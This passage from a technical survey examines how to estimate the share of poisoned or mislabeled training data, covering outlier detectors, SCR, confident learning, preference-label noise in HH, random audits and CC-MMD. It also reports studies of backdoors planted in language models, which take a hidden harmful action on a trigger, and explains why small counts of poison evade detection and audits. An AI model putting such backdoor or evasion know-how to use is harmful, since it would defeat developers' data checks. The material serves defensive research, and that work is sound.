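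Other neighbour-based scores were much more stable. The simplified local outlier factor, which compares how sparse the data are around an image with how sparse they are around its neighbours, had an AUC of at least 99.86% for this trigger when the poisoned share was between 0.01% and 5%. At 10% its AUC fell to 63%, but using 256 neighbours raised it to 99.99%. A batch with 10% poison contains about 205 poisoned images, so a neighbourhood of 256 has to include some clean ones. Here too, a suitable number of neighbours depends on how much poison there might be, although an upper limit on the share is enough to choose one.

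Even an excellent ranking of samples by suspicion doesn't show what share of them is poisoned. In the simplest test by Huang and colleagues, 0.01% of 2.3 million image-caption pairs, or about 230, were poisoned. An AUC of 99.86% means that, on average, about 3,200 clean pairs rank above a poisoned one. Huang and colleagues removed the top-ranked 10% of the data and retrained the model, which lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to zero and accuracy by less than one percentage point. The defence worked, but the share of data it flagged was a thousand times the share that was poisoned.

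### Detection with clean reference images

SCR, the method of Yang and colleagues, makes no assumption about the poisoned share but needs images the developer knows are clean, by default 30 from each class. It approximates the representation of each suspect image as a weighted average of clean images from the same class. The residual, which is the part the average fails to reproduce, should be small and unsystematic for a clean image. If poisoned images share a trigger, their residuals should point in a similar direction.

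Within each class, SCR uses EM to fit the mixture

(1 − π)·N(0, I) + π·N(u, I)

to the residuals. The first component is centred on zero because clean images should leave no systematic residual, and u is the shift that the poisoned images share. SCR compares the length of u across classes and examines only those where it is unusually large. It then scores every image in those classes by how far its residual extends in the direction of u, and flags scores that are too high compared with those of the clean reference images.

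Yang and colleagues use this mixture model to find the direction u, not to estimate the share of poisoned samples. They restrict the weight π to a preset range and do not use its fitted value in later steps, so an estimate of the share has to come from the flags.

SCR flagged nothing in the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets, so its estimate of zero was correct. In the poisoned versions, it caught at least 98% of the poisoned samples under every attack. Its average false-alarm rate was 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and lower on the other two datasets.

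For small shares, however, a false-alarm rate of 2% is not small. The table applies the flagged-share formula to some of the CIFAR-10 results.

| Attack | Poisoned share | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPP | 1% | 100% | 0.56% | 1.6% |
| BadNets | 1% | 98.2% | 1.02% | 2.0% |
| Adap-Blend | 1% | 98.6% | 3.57% | 4.5% |
| TaCT | 2% | 99.8% | 5.94% | 7.8% |
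| COMBAT | 5% | 99.96% | 0.74% | 5.7% |
| FTrojan | 5% | 100% | 2.12% | 7.0% |

At a true share of 1%, the flagged share varies by a factor of almost three. TaCT at 2% has a higher flagged share than any attack at 5%. SCR is evidently better for detecting whether a dataset is poisoned than for estimating how much of it is.

The false alarms are concentrated in the target class. If SCR examines only that class, which is a tenth of CIFAR-10, flagging 1.96% of all clean images means flagging about a fifth of the clean images in the class. Yang and colleagues had set the threshold for a nominal rate of 1%. When they removed the step that selects suspicious classes and applied the threshold to every class, the false-alarm rate rose to between 47% and 63%. They explain that SCR fits the direction u to the images under inspection, so chance patterns among those images raise their scores. SCR doesn't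 use the reference images to fit u, so their scores stay lower.

The true share is also unclear for some of these attacks. Adap-Blend, TaCT and WaNet add altered images with correct labels, and Yang and colleagues report these separately. Since someone altered them on purpose, they count as poisoned too. Including them raises the share from 2% to 5% for TaCT and from 5% to 15% for WaNet, where SCR flagged 6.3% of the dataset.

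SCR still assumes that the attacker has a single target class. If an attacker targeted half the classes, none of those classes would stand out from the rest. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

### Backdoors and natural features

Every detector described so far relies on some property that poison is supposed to have, such as a low loss, a second cluster or stable predictions. Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that some such assumption is unavoidable. A backdoor trigger is a feature of the input that goes with a particular label, and ordinary datasets contain many such features. Without further information about the clean distribution, a trigger planted by an attacker is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

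The argument is closely related to the proof that the poisoned share is not identifiable in Huber's model. Suppose 0.5% of the images in a dataset contain a certain pattern and are labelled "ship". An attacker may have added them, or the pattern may be a harbour company's logo that appears on real ships. Both histories can produce the same dataset, but the poisoned share is 0.5% in the first case and zero in the second.

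Huang and colleagues found a case of this kind in a public dataset of captioned web images. Their detector ranked several similar pictures of a birthday cake as highly suspicious. The dataset contained 798 such pictures, about 0.035% of the data, all with the same caption. Nobody is known to have planted them. The researchers then searched for a pattern that would make a trained model associate any image with that caption. The pattern they recovered worked on 92% of test images for their own model, and a pattern recovered from a publicly released model worked on 99%. The same search for an ordinary caption about a great white shark produced patterns that worked on 45% and 13%.

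Khaddaj and colleagues respond to their own argument by explicitly assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, which lets them prove that a detection method works. HARVEY similarly looks for whatever a network learns most easily. The assumption is reasonable when an attacker wants a reliable trigger. But a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so a method that always flags that feature would report poison where there is none. It could also miss a weak backdoor if a natural feature is stronger.

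Researchers can also use trusted reference data to distinguish a natural feature from a planted one, but only if the reference sample is large enough to contain the natural feature. With 300 reference images, the default for SCR on CIFAR-10, there is a 90% chance that the sample includes no example of a feature as rare as the birthday cake. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 8,600 images. If the sample is smaller, a harmless rare feature and a trigger may both be absent from it.

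A more practical reply is that a trigger's origin doesn't matter for safety. Anyone who knows about the birthday cake can exploit it, so a developer may want to remove those images even if nobody planted them. Huang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, under mild assumptions, detecting and removing backdoor data is equivalent to training a robust model. This is a good reason to keep using detectors, but their flags then include natural triggers as well as planted ones. Someone who wants to know whether a supplier cheated needs the number of samples that were altered on purpose, and the birthday cakes would be counted against an innocent supplier.

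### Whether the share is the right quantity

For backdoors, the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share. The experiment with 250 poisoned documents described at the start, which Souly and colleagues published in October 2025, provided some evidence for this.

In a corpus of a billion documents, 250 is one document in four million. In the earlier example of misfit, EM estimated a poisoned share of 3% in a dataset with no poison. The same error here would be 30 million documents, 120,000 times the number the attacker needs. To bring the error below 250 documents, the developer would have to describe the clean data correctly down to groups as small as one document in four million.

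Even a developer who knew the exact distributions of clean and poisoned scores could not reliably estimate a count of 250 poisoned documents in a billion. If clean scores follow N(0,1) and poisoned scores follow N(3,1), the standard error of the estimated count is roughly 400 documents. The flagged-share correction is even less precise. For a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, measuring that rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point takes more than five million clean samples, and an error of that size still corresponds to about 100,000 documents.

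In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share, on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. The poisoned examples trained the model to take a hidden, harmful action when it saw a trigger. They considered a backdoor installed if it worked on at least 90% of prompts with the trigger.

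No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common at about 1,000. With 795 clean examples, 750 poisoned ones make up 49% of the dataset, so even a very high share was not enough. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the runs by share instead of count, they found no steady trend. This supports the finding of Souly and colleagues, although the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four.

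The number of poisoned examples doesn't fully determine the outcome either. For one combination of clean and poisoned examples near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so the loss couldn't be used to tell which runs had learned the backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor also varies. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned small language models to recognise malicious prompts. About 25 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 were enough for one with seven billion. Because the clean dataset was the same size throughout, the experiment can't show whether the count or the share of poisoned examples matters, but it does show that the threshold depends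 on the model. Across this and the other two studies, the number needed ranged from 15 to about 1,000. A developer who knew the exact number of poisoned examples would therefore still be unsure whether a backdoor had taken hold.

The share remains the natural measure of general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly poisoned text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text than matching models trained on clean data only. The increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, approximately followed a power law,

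damage ≈ C·εᵃ.

The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

A non-integer exponent is surprising, because simple theory predicts a = 2. A small shift away from the parameters that minimize the loss on clean data raises that loss in proportion to the square of the shift. If a small share ε of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, the damage is proportional to ε². Doubling the share would quadruple the damage, and very small shares would do almost no damage. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the training objective depends smoothly on ε near a well-defined optimum.

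The paper then describes a regression model that does not follow the rule, because rare and extreme examples carry much of the useful information in its data. The learner limits the influence of extreme values. A higher limit preserves more information from rare clean examples but also gives each poisoned one more influence. The best limit depends on ε, which changes the exponent. If the probability of a value above t falls as t^(−q), the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. For q = 3, these are 0.6 and 1.33, so halving the poisoned share would reduce the damage by 34% in the first case and by 60% in the second.

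When the exponent is smaller, small shares do relatively more harm than the simple theory predicts. Still, with an exponent of 0.6, a share of 0.000025%, or 250 documents in a billion, would do less than a five-hundredth of the general damage of a share of 1%. A developer who watched only the model's performance on clean text would be unlikely to notice the poisoning, even if it had installed a working backdoor.

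## Real datasets with an unknown share, and random audits

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew the true share of corrupted samples, usually because they had corrupted the data themselves. In an ordinary dataset the true share is unknown, so how informative an estimate is depends on what the researchers counted as corrupted and whether anyone checked the result independently.

### The estimate of 25% for Anthropic's dialogue data

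Fujisawa and colleagues applied Hölder-DPO to the original version of Anthropic's HH dialogue dataset and estimated that about 25% of its preferences were flipped. This was their highest estimate among three unaltered datasets. They used the default γ = 2, although their own test with known flips had shown that the estimate can depend strongly on γ.

Fujisawa and colleagues define a corrupted pair as one whose recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. Their only direct check was reading some of the flagged pairs. In one, a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both answers give advice, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues call this a flip because the other answer is more helpful. But HH also covers harmlessness, and by that standard the annotator chose correctly.

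Honest disagreement can raise the estimate too. Suppose annotators all report their true preferences but split 80 to 20 on every pair, and the model predicts this split correctly. The Hölder-DPO formula then gives a share of 14%, even though no label was flipped.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reached a similar figure with a different method in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, then averaged the scores. For about 25% of the pairs, the rejected answer had the higher average score. As a check, they asked GPT-4 to judge pairs from the validation set, in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the labels in the group where the rejected answer's score was furthest ahead, 54% where the two scores were almost equal, and 96% where the chosen answer's score was furthest ahead.

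This is good evidence that the ranking finds doubtful labels, but it doesn't confirm the 25%. That figure includes pairs just below the dividing line, where GPT-4 agreed with the labels close to 50% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would contradict 25% of the labels if opinion split 75 to 25 on every pair and everyone answered sincerely. The match with Hölder-DPO adds little evidence, because both methods look for labels that conflict with a model trained on the same dataset.

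A small random check of HH produced a higher number because it measured factual errors in the preferred answers rather than wrong preference labels. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators examined 50 examples drawn at random from a filtered part of the dataset, and more than 40% of the preferred answers were factually wrong. A wrong answer can still be the better of two, so the preference label may be right. With only 50 examples, the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 57%.

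### Where the range of 20% to 40% comes from

Cao and colleagues write that often between 20% and 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. They cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collects noise rates from earlier papers and counts a preference as noisy if it differs from a reference such as an expert's choice. Only one entry in its list, 19% to 37%, is for human annotators. The others are for AI judges (15% to 41%) and reward models (21% to 37%). Most of the range therefore reflects mistakes by AI systems rather than errors in human labels. It also counts every honest disagreement with the reference as noise.

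Even if every pair has a right answer, the disagreement rate doesn't determine the error rate. Two annotators who independently make mistakes at a rate e will disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the pairs. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If the researchers were always right, the crowd workers were wrong about 37% of the time. If both groups were equally error-prone, each was wrong about 24% of the time. If the two groups wanted different things from a chatbot, neither may have made any mistakes.

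Some researchers do separate disagreement from error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, and finds that annotators preferred different answers in 24% of them. The figure leaves out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. The 24% is close to the estimated share of flips in HH, but it measures differences of opinion.

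Much disagreement also disappears when annotators may call a tie. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs and could rate the answers as equally good. The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and made opposite choices on only 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group saw a tie and the other didn't. If people had been forced to choose and had settled ties by tossing a coin, the groups would have made opposite choices on at least 17% of the pairs. The same opinions could thus give a "noise rate" of 4.5%, 17% or 30%, depending on the interface and the definition.

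A single person's judgments may be unstable too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same annotator gave on similar prompts. The median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these comparisons in the PRISM dataset, and on about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since similar prompts can deserve different scores. But where someone has no stable preference, there is no true label to flip, so the share of flipped labels isn't well defined.

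### Better training after cleaning

When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from HH, models trained on the rest won more comparisons judged by GPT-4, whichever training method they used. Plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. Wang and colleagues improved a reward model by reversing the labels of the most doubtful 20% of pairs. Cao and colleagues trained on the unaltered MultiPref data with a reliability estimate for each annotator, which raised an eight-billion-parameter model's win rate, corrected for answer length, from 36.7% to 41.1%.

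The NBAM results showed that a method can improve a model even if its estimated share is wrong. Suppose 10% of the pairs in a dataset are flipped and another 15% are close calls that teach the model almost nothing. Removing all 25% will improve the model, even though only 10% of the pairs are flipped. Wang and colleagues found many close calls in HH. A reward model trained only on pairs ranked between the 20th and 40th percentiles was right about half the time, no better than chance.

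The win rate also depends on the judge. If GPT-4 rewards helpfulness, removing pairs in which an annotator sensibly preferred the less informative answer to a dangerous question could raise the win rate even though those labels were correct. Trying several removal fractions wouldn't reveal the share of errors either. The best fraction is the one at which removing another pair would do as much good as harm, and this depends on the model and the amount of data as well as on the share of errors.

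### Confident learning

For datasets with classes rather than preferences, *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a well-known method of the same name. It uses a classifier's predictions for samples the classifier didn't train on. Each class has a threshold, which is the average probability the classifier gives that class on samples labeled with it. A sample counts as confidently belonging to a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, the method picks the most probable one.

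Suppose a dataset has 1,000 emails labelled "legitimate" and 500 labelled "spam". Of those labelled "legitimate", 720 are confidently classified as legitimate, 80 as spam, and 200 as neither. The method estimates the error rate as 80 out of 800, or 10%, and applies it to all 1,000, which gives 100 errors. Of those labelled "spam", 380 are confidently classified as spam and 20 as legitimate, so the error rate is 5%, which gives 25 errors. The estimated share of wrong labels is therefore 125/1,500, or 8.3%. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the sample's true class. This may be roughly true of a careless annotator's errors, but it isn't true when someone deliberately chooses which samples to mislabel.

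Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran an unusually thorough human check of this approach in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They applied it to ten standard datasets and flagged as many samples as it estimated to be wrong. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged sample, or each of a random selection for the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%.

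The table gives the shares for five of the datasets, calculated from the published counts. The last column includes only samples where most workers chose the replacement label the method had suggested.

| Dataset | Estimated share | Confirmed by workers | Clear replacement label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.4% | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 10.9% | 5.8% | 2.9% |
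| IMDB (film reviews) | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The method's estimate was close to the confirmed share for the newsgroup posts but five times the confirmed share for CIFAR-10. Cases of honest disagreement also counted as errors. For 552 of the 725 film reviews with a "wrong" label, no answer had a majority among the workers. In ImageNet, 597 of the 2,916 confirmed errors were photographs to which both labels applied.

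The confirmed shares are lower bounds in one respect, because the workers saw only flagged samples and couldn't find errors the method had missed. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning finds on CIFAR-10 don't closely match the ones people recognise. Pickler and colleagues found that no detector was best in every setting, so another method might well have flagged different images. To learn how many errors remain, someone has to inspect samples that no detector has flagged.

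### Inspecting a random subset

In a random audit, the developer draws m samples at random from the finished dataset, and inspectors decide whether each one is corrupted. If they find k corrupted samples, the estimated share is k/m. The method needs no description of P or Q.

The audit is valid because the developer draws the samples at random, which gives each one the same chance of inspection, whoever wrote it and however ordinary its score. Even an adaptive adversary who has seen the whole dataset can't keep the poison out of the audit, provided the data can't change after the draw and the adversary can't predict which samples the developer will pick. The random draw and the inspectors' judgments together let the audit give an upper limit on the poisoned share, which Blanchard, Lee and Scott proved impossible from the data alone.

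The number k follows a binomial distribution with m trials and probability ε, to a very good approximation if the audit covers only a small part of the dataset. Unless k is small, the 95% interval is roughly

k/m ± 1.96·√[(k/m)(1 − k/m)/m].

Estimating the number of flips in HH would take little work if people could agree on what counts as a flip. About 1,800 randomly chosen pairs would be enough to measure a share near 25% to within two percentage points.

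For small k, the exact interval is better. Its upper end is the share at which inspectors would have a 2.5% chance of finding k or fewer corrupted samples, and its lower end is the share at which they would have a 2.5% chance of finding k or more. If they inspect 3,000 samples, the interval is 0.7% to 1.4% when they find 30 corrupted ones and 0.02% to 0.29% when they find three.

If they find none, only an upper limit is of interest. The probability of seeing no poison in m samples is (1 − ε)ᵐ, and setting this to 5% gives

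ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is known as the rule of three. With m = 3,000 and no poison found, the share is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The limit is the same for a dataset of 100,000 documents as for one of a billion, but a share of 0.1% in a billion documents is a million documents. That is 4,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor.

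To lower the limit to one in a million, inspectors would have to examine about three million samples without finding any poison. At one minute each, this would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Ruling out 250 documents in a billion would take 12 million samples.

An audit can also bound the number of errors a detector missed. In CIFAR-10, crowd workers confirmed that 54 of the 275 flagged labels were wrong, but they never saw the other 9,725 images. If they had checked a random 300 of those and found no errors, then, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the 9,725, or about 97 images, would be mislabeled. The total error rate would then be between 0.5% and 1.5%.

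### When inspectors make mistakes

These limits apply only to corruption that inspectors can recognise. If they notice half of the poison, the limit from a clean audit doubles to 6/m. If nobody knows what fraction they notice, the audit can't limit the total share. Besides reading a sample, inspectors can trace its source, compare it with an original copy or ask a trusted annotator for a new label. But an image with an invisible trigger may still pass, and inspectors can't tell from a single preference whether the annotator lied or had unusual taste.

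False alarms distort the estimate most when poison is rare. Suppose inspectors flag every poisoned sample but also 1% of the clean ones. The table shows the expected results of an audit of 3,000 samples.

| True share | Samples condemned | Share reported | Condemned samples that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 1.0% | none |
| 0.01% | 30.3 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 33.0 | 1.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 59.7 | 2.0% | 50% |
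| 10% | 327.0 | 10.9% | 92% |

At a true share of 0.1%, an audit of 3,000 samples would find about three poisoned samples and raise about 30 false alarms. The number of false alarms typically varies by five or six between audits. If the developer knew that the false-alarm rate was exactly 1%, they could subtract it, as with an automatic detector's flags. But a typical audit of a clean dataset would then need about 27,000 samples, instead of 3,000, to rule out a share of 0.1%. If the false-alarm rate were uncertain by a tenth of a percentage point, even an unlimited audit couldn't distinguish 0.1% from zero.

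A better remedy is to reinspect the samples judged to be poisoned. There are only about 33 of them, so the inspection can be slow and careful. If a second inspector made independent mistakes at the same rate, fewer than one false alarm would remain on average. In practice the mistakes won't be fully independent, because a document in a rare dialect may look suspicious to both inspectors.

### Correcting a detector's scores with a small audit

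A developer who has audited 3,000 documents may also have a detector's score for every document in the dataset. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) presents a method called contamination-corrected maximum mean discrepancy (CC-MMD), which combines the audit results with the scores without assuming that the scores are any good.

One part of it counts the clean samples, and the same calculation gives the corrupted share. Let gᵢ be a score between 0 and 1 for how likely sample i is to be corrupted, and let Zᵢ be its true indicator, which inspectors reveal for the audited samples. The corrected estimate is

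(average of gᵢ over the whole dataset) + (average of Zᵢ − gᵢ over the audited samples).

Because the developer chose the audited samples at random, the second average equals, in expectation, the average error of the scores over the whole dataset. Adding it therefore cancels that error in expectation and leaves the true share. Gligić and Farahi prove this for a fixed dataset and fixed scores, so the result holds even if an attacker has shaped the poison to fool the detector. But the scores must not depend on which samples are drawn for the audit, so a developer who trains the detector on audited samples needs a separate audit to correct its scores.

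Suppose the detector's scores average 2% over a million documents. Inspectors audit a random 3,000 of them and find that 6% are poisoned, while the scores for those 3,000 average 2.1%. The corrected estimate is 2% + (6% − 2.1%) = 5.9%, about three times the average score for the full dataset.

Accurate detector scores make the estimate more precise. With a true share of 10% and an audit of 1,000 samples, the audit alone has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. Adding a detector that scores every sample as 0 or 1, catches 90% of poisoned samples and flags 2% of clean ones reduces this to 0.53 points. The audit alone would need more than three times as many samples to match that. If the attacker gets all but 2% of the poisoned samples past the detector, the standard error is 1.05 points, slightly worse than with the audit alone, but the estimate is still centred on the true share.

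CC-MMD is mainly for training models on the clean part of a contaminated dataset. Maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between two distributions by comparing the average similarity of samples within each distribution with the average similarity across the two. If the developer knew every indicator, they could leave the corrupted samples out of these averages. CC-MMD instead uses the scores and corrects each sum with the audited errors, scaled up to the size of the dataset. The corrected sums are right on average over possible audits. The final distance is made up of their ratios, which have a small bias. The error from auditing only some samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

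In one test, Gligić and Farahi fitted a straight line with a true slope of 2 to data that contained clusters of outliers. Across 200 simulated datasets, the average slope was 0.92 with ordinary least squares and 1.32 with Huber regression, a standard robust method. CC-MMD gave 2.00, with 35% less error than a fit to the audited samples alone. The scores were poor, with an AUC of 0.66.

In another test, the contamination resembled poison that looks like clean data. Gligić and Farahi predicted the strength of concrete that had cured for 28 days, but mixed in samples that had cured for a week or less and removed the curing time from the data. With half the training set contaminated and a fifth of it audited, CC-MMD's error was 34% lower than that of the next-best method that used the full dataset. In a third test, they trained image generators on 10,000 pictures, 60% of which showed other characters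 instead of the intended handwritten digits. Using an audit of 1,000 pictures to correct the training reduced the distance between generated and real digits by a factor of 21. When contamination was very high, training on the audited pictures alone worked about as well, because the rest of the dataset contained few clean ones.

None of these tests included an adversary, and Gligić and Farahi leave adversarial contamination to future work. The proof for the estimated share holds wherever the poison is placed, but it assumes that inspectors make no mistakes. If they label 1% of clean samples as poisoned, the corrected estimate for a clean dataset is 1% on average, however large the audit. A random audit is also unlikely to find very rare poison. If the detector misses 250 poisoned documents in a billion, an audit of 3,000 has less than one chance in a thousand of including any of them.
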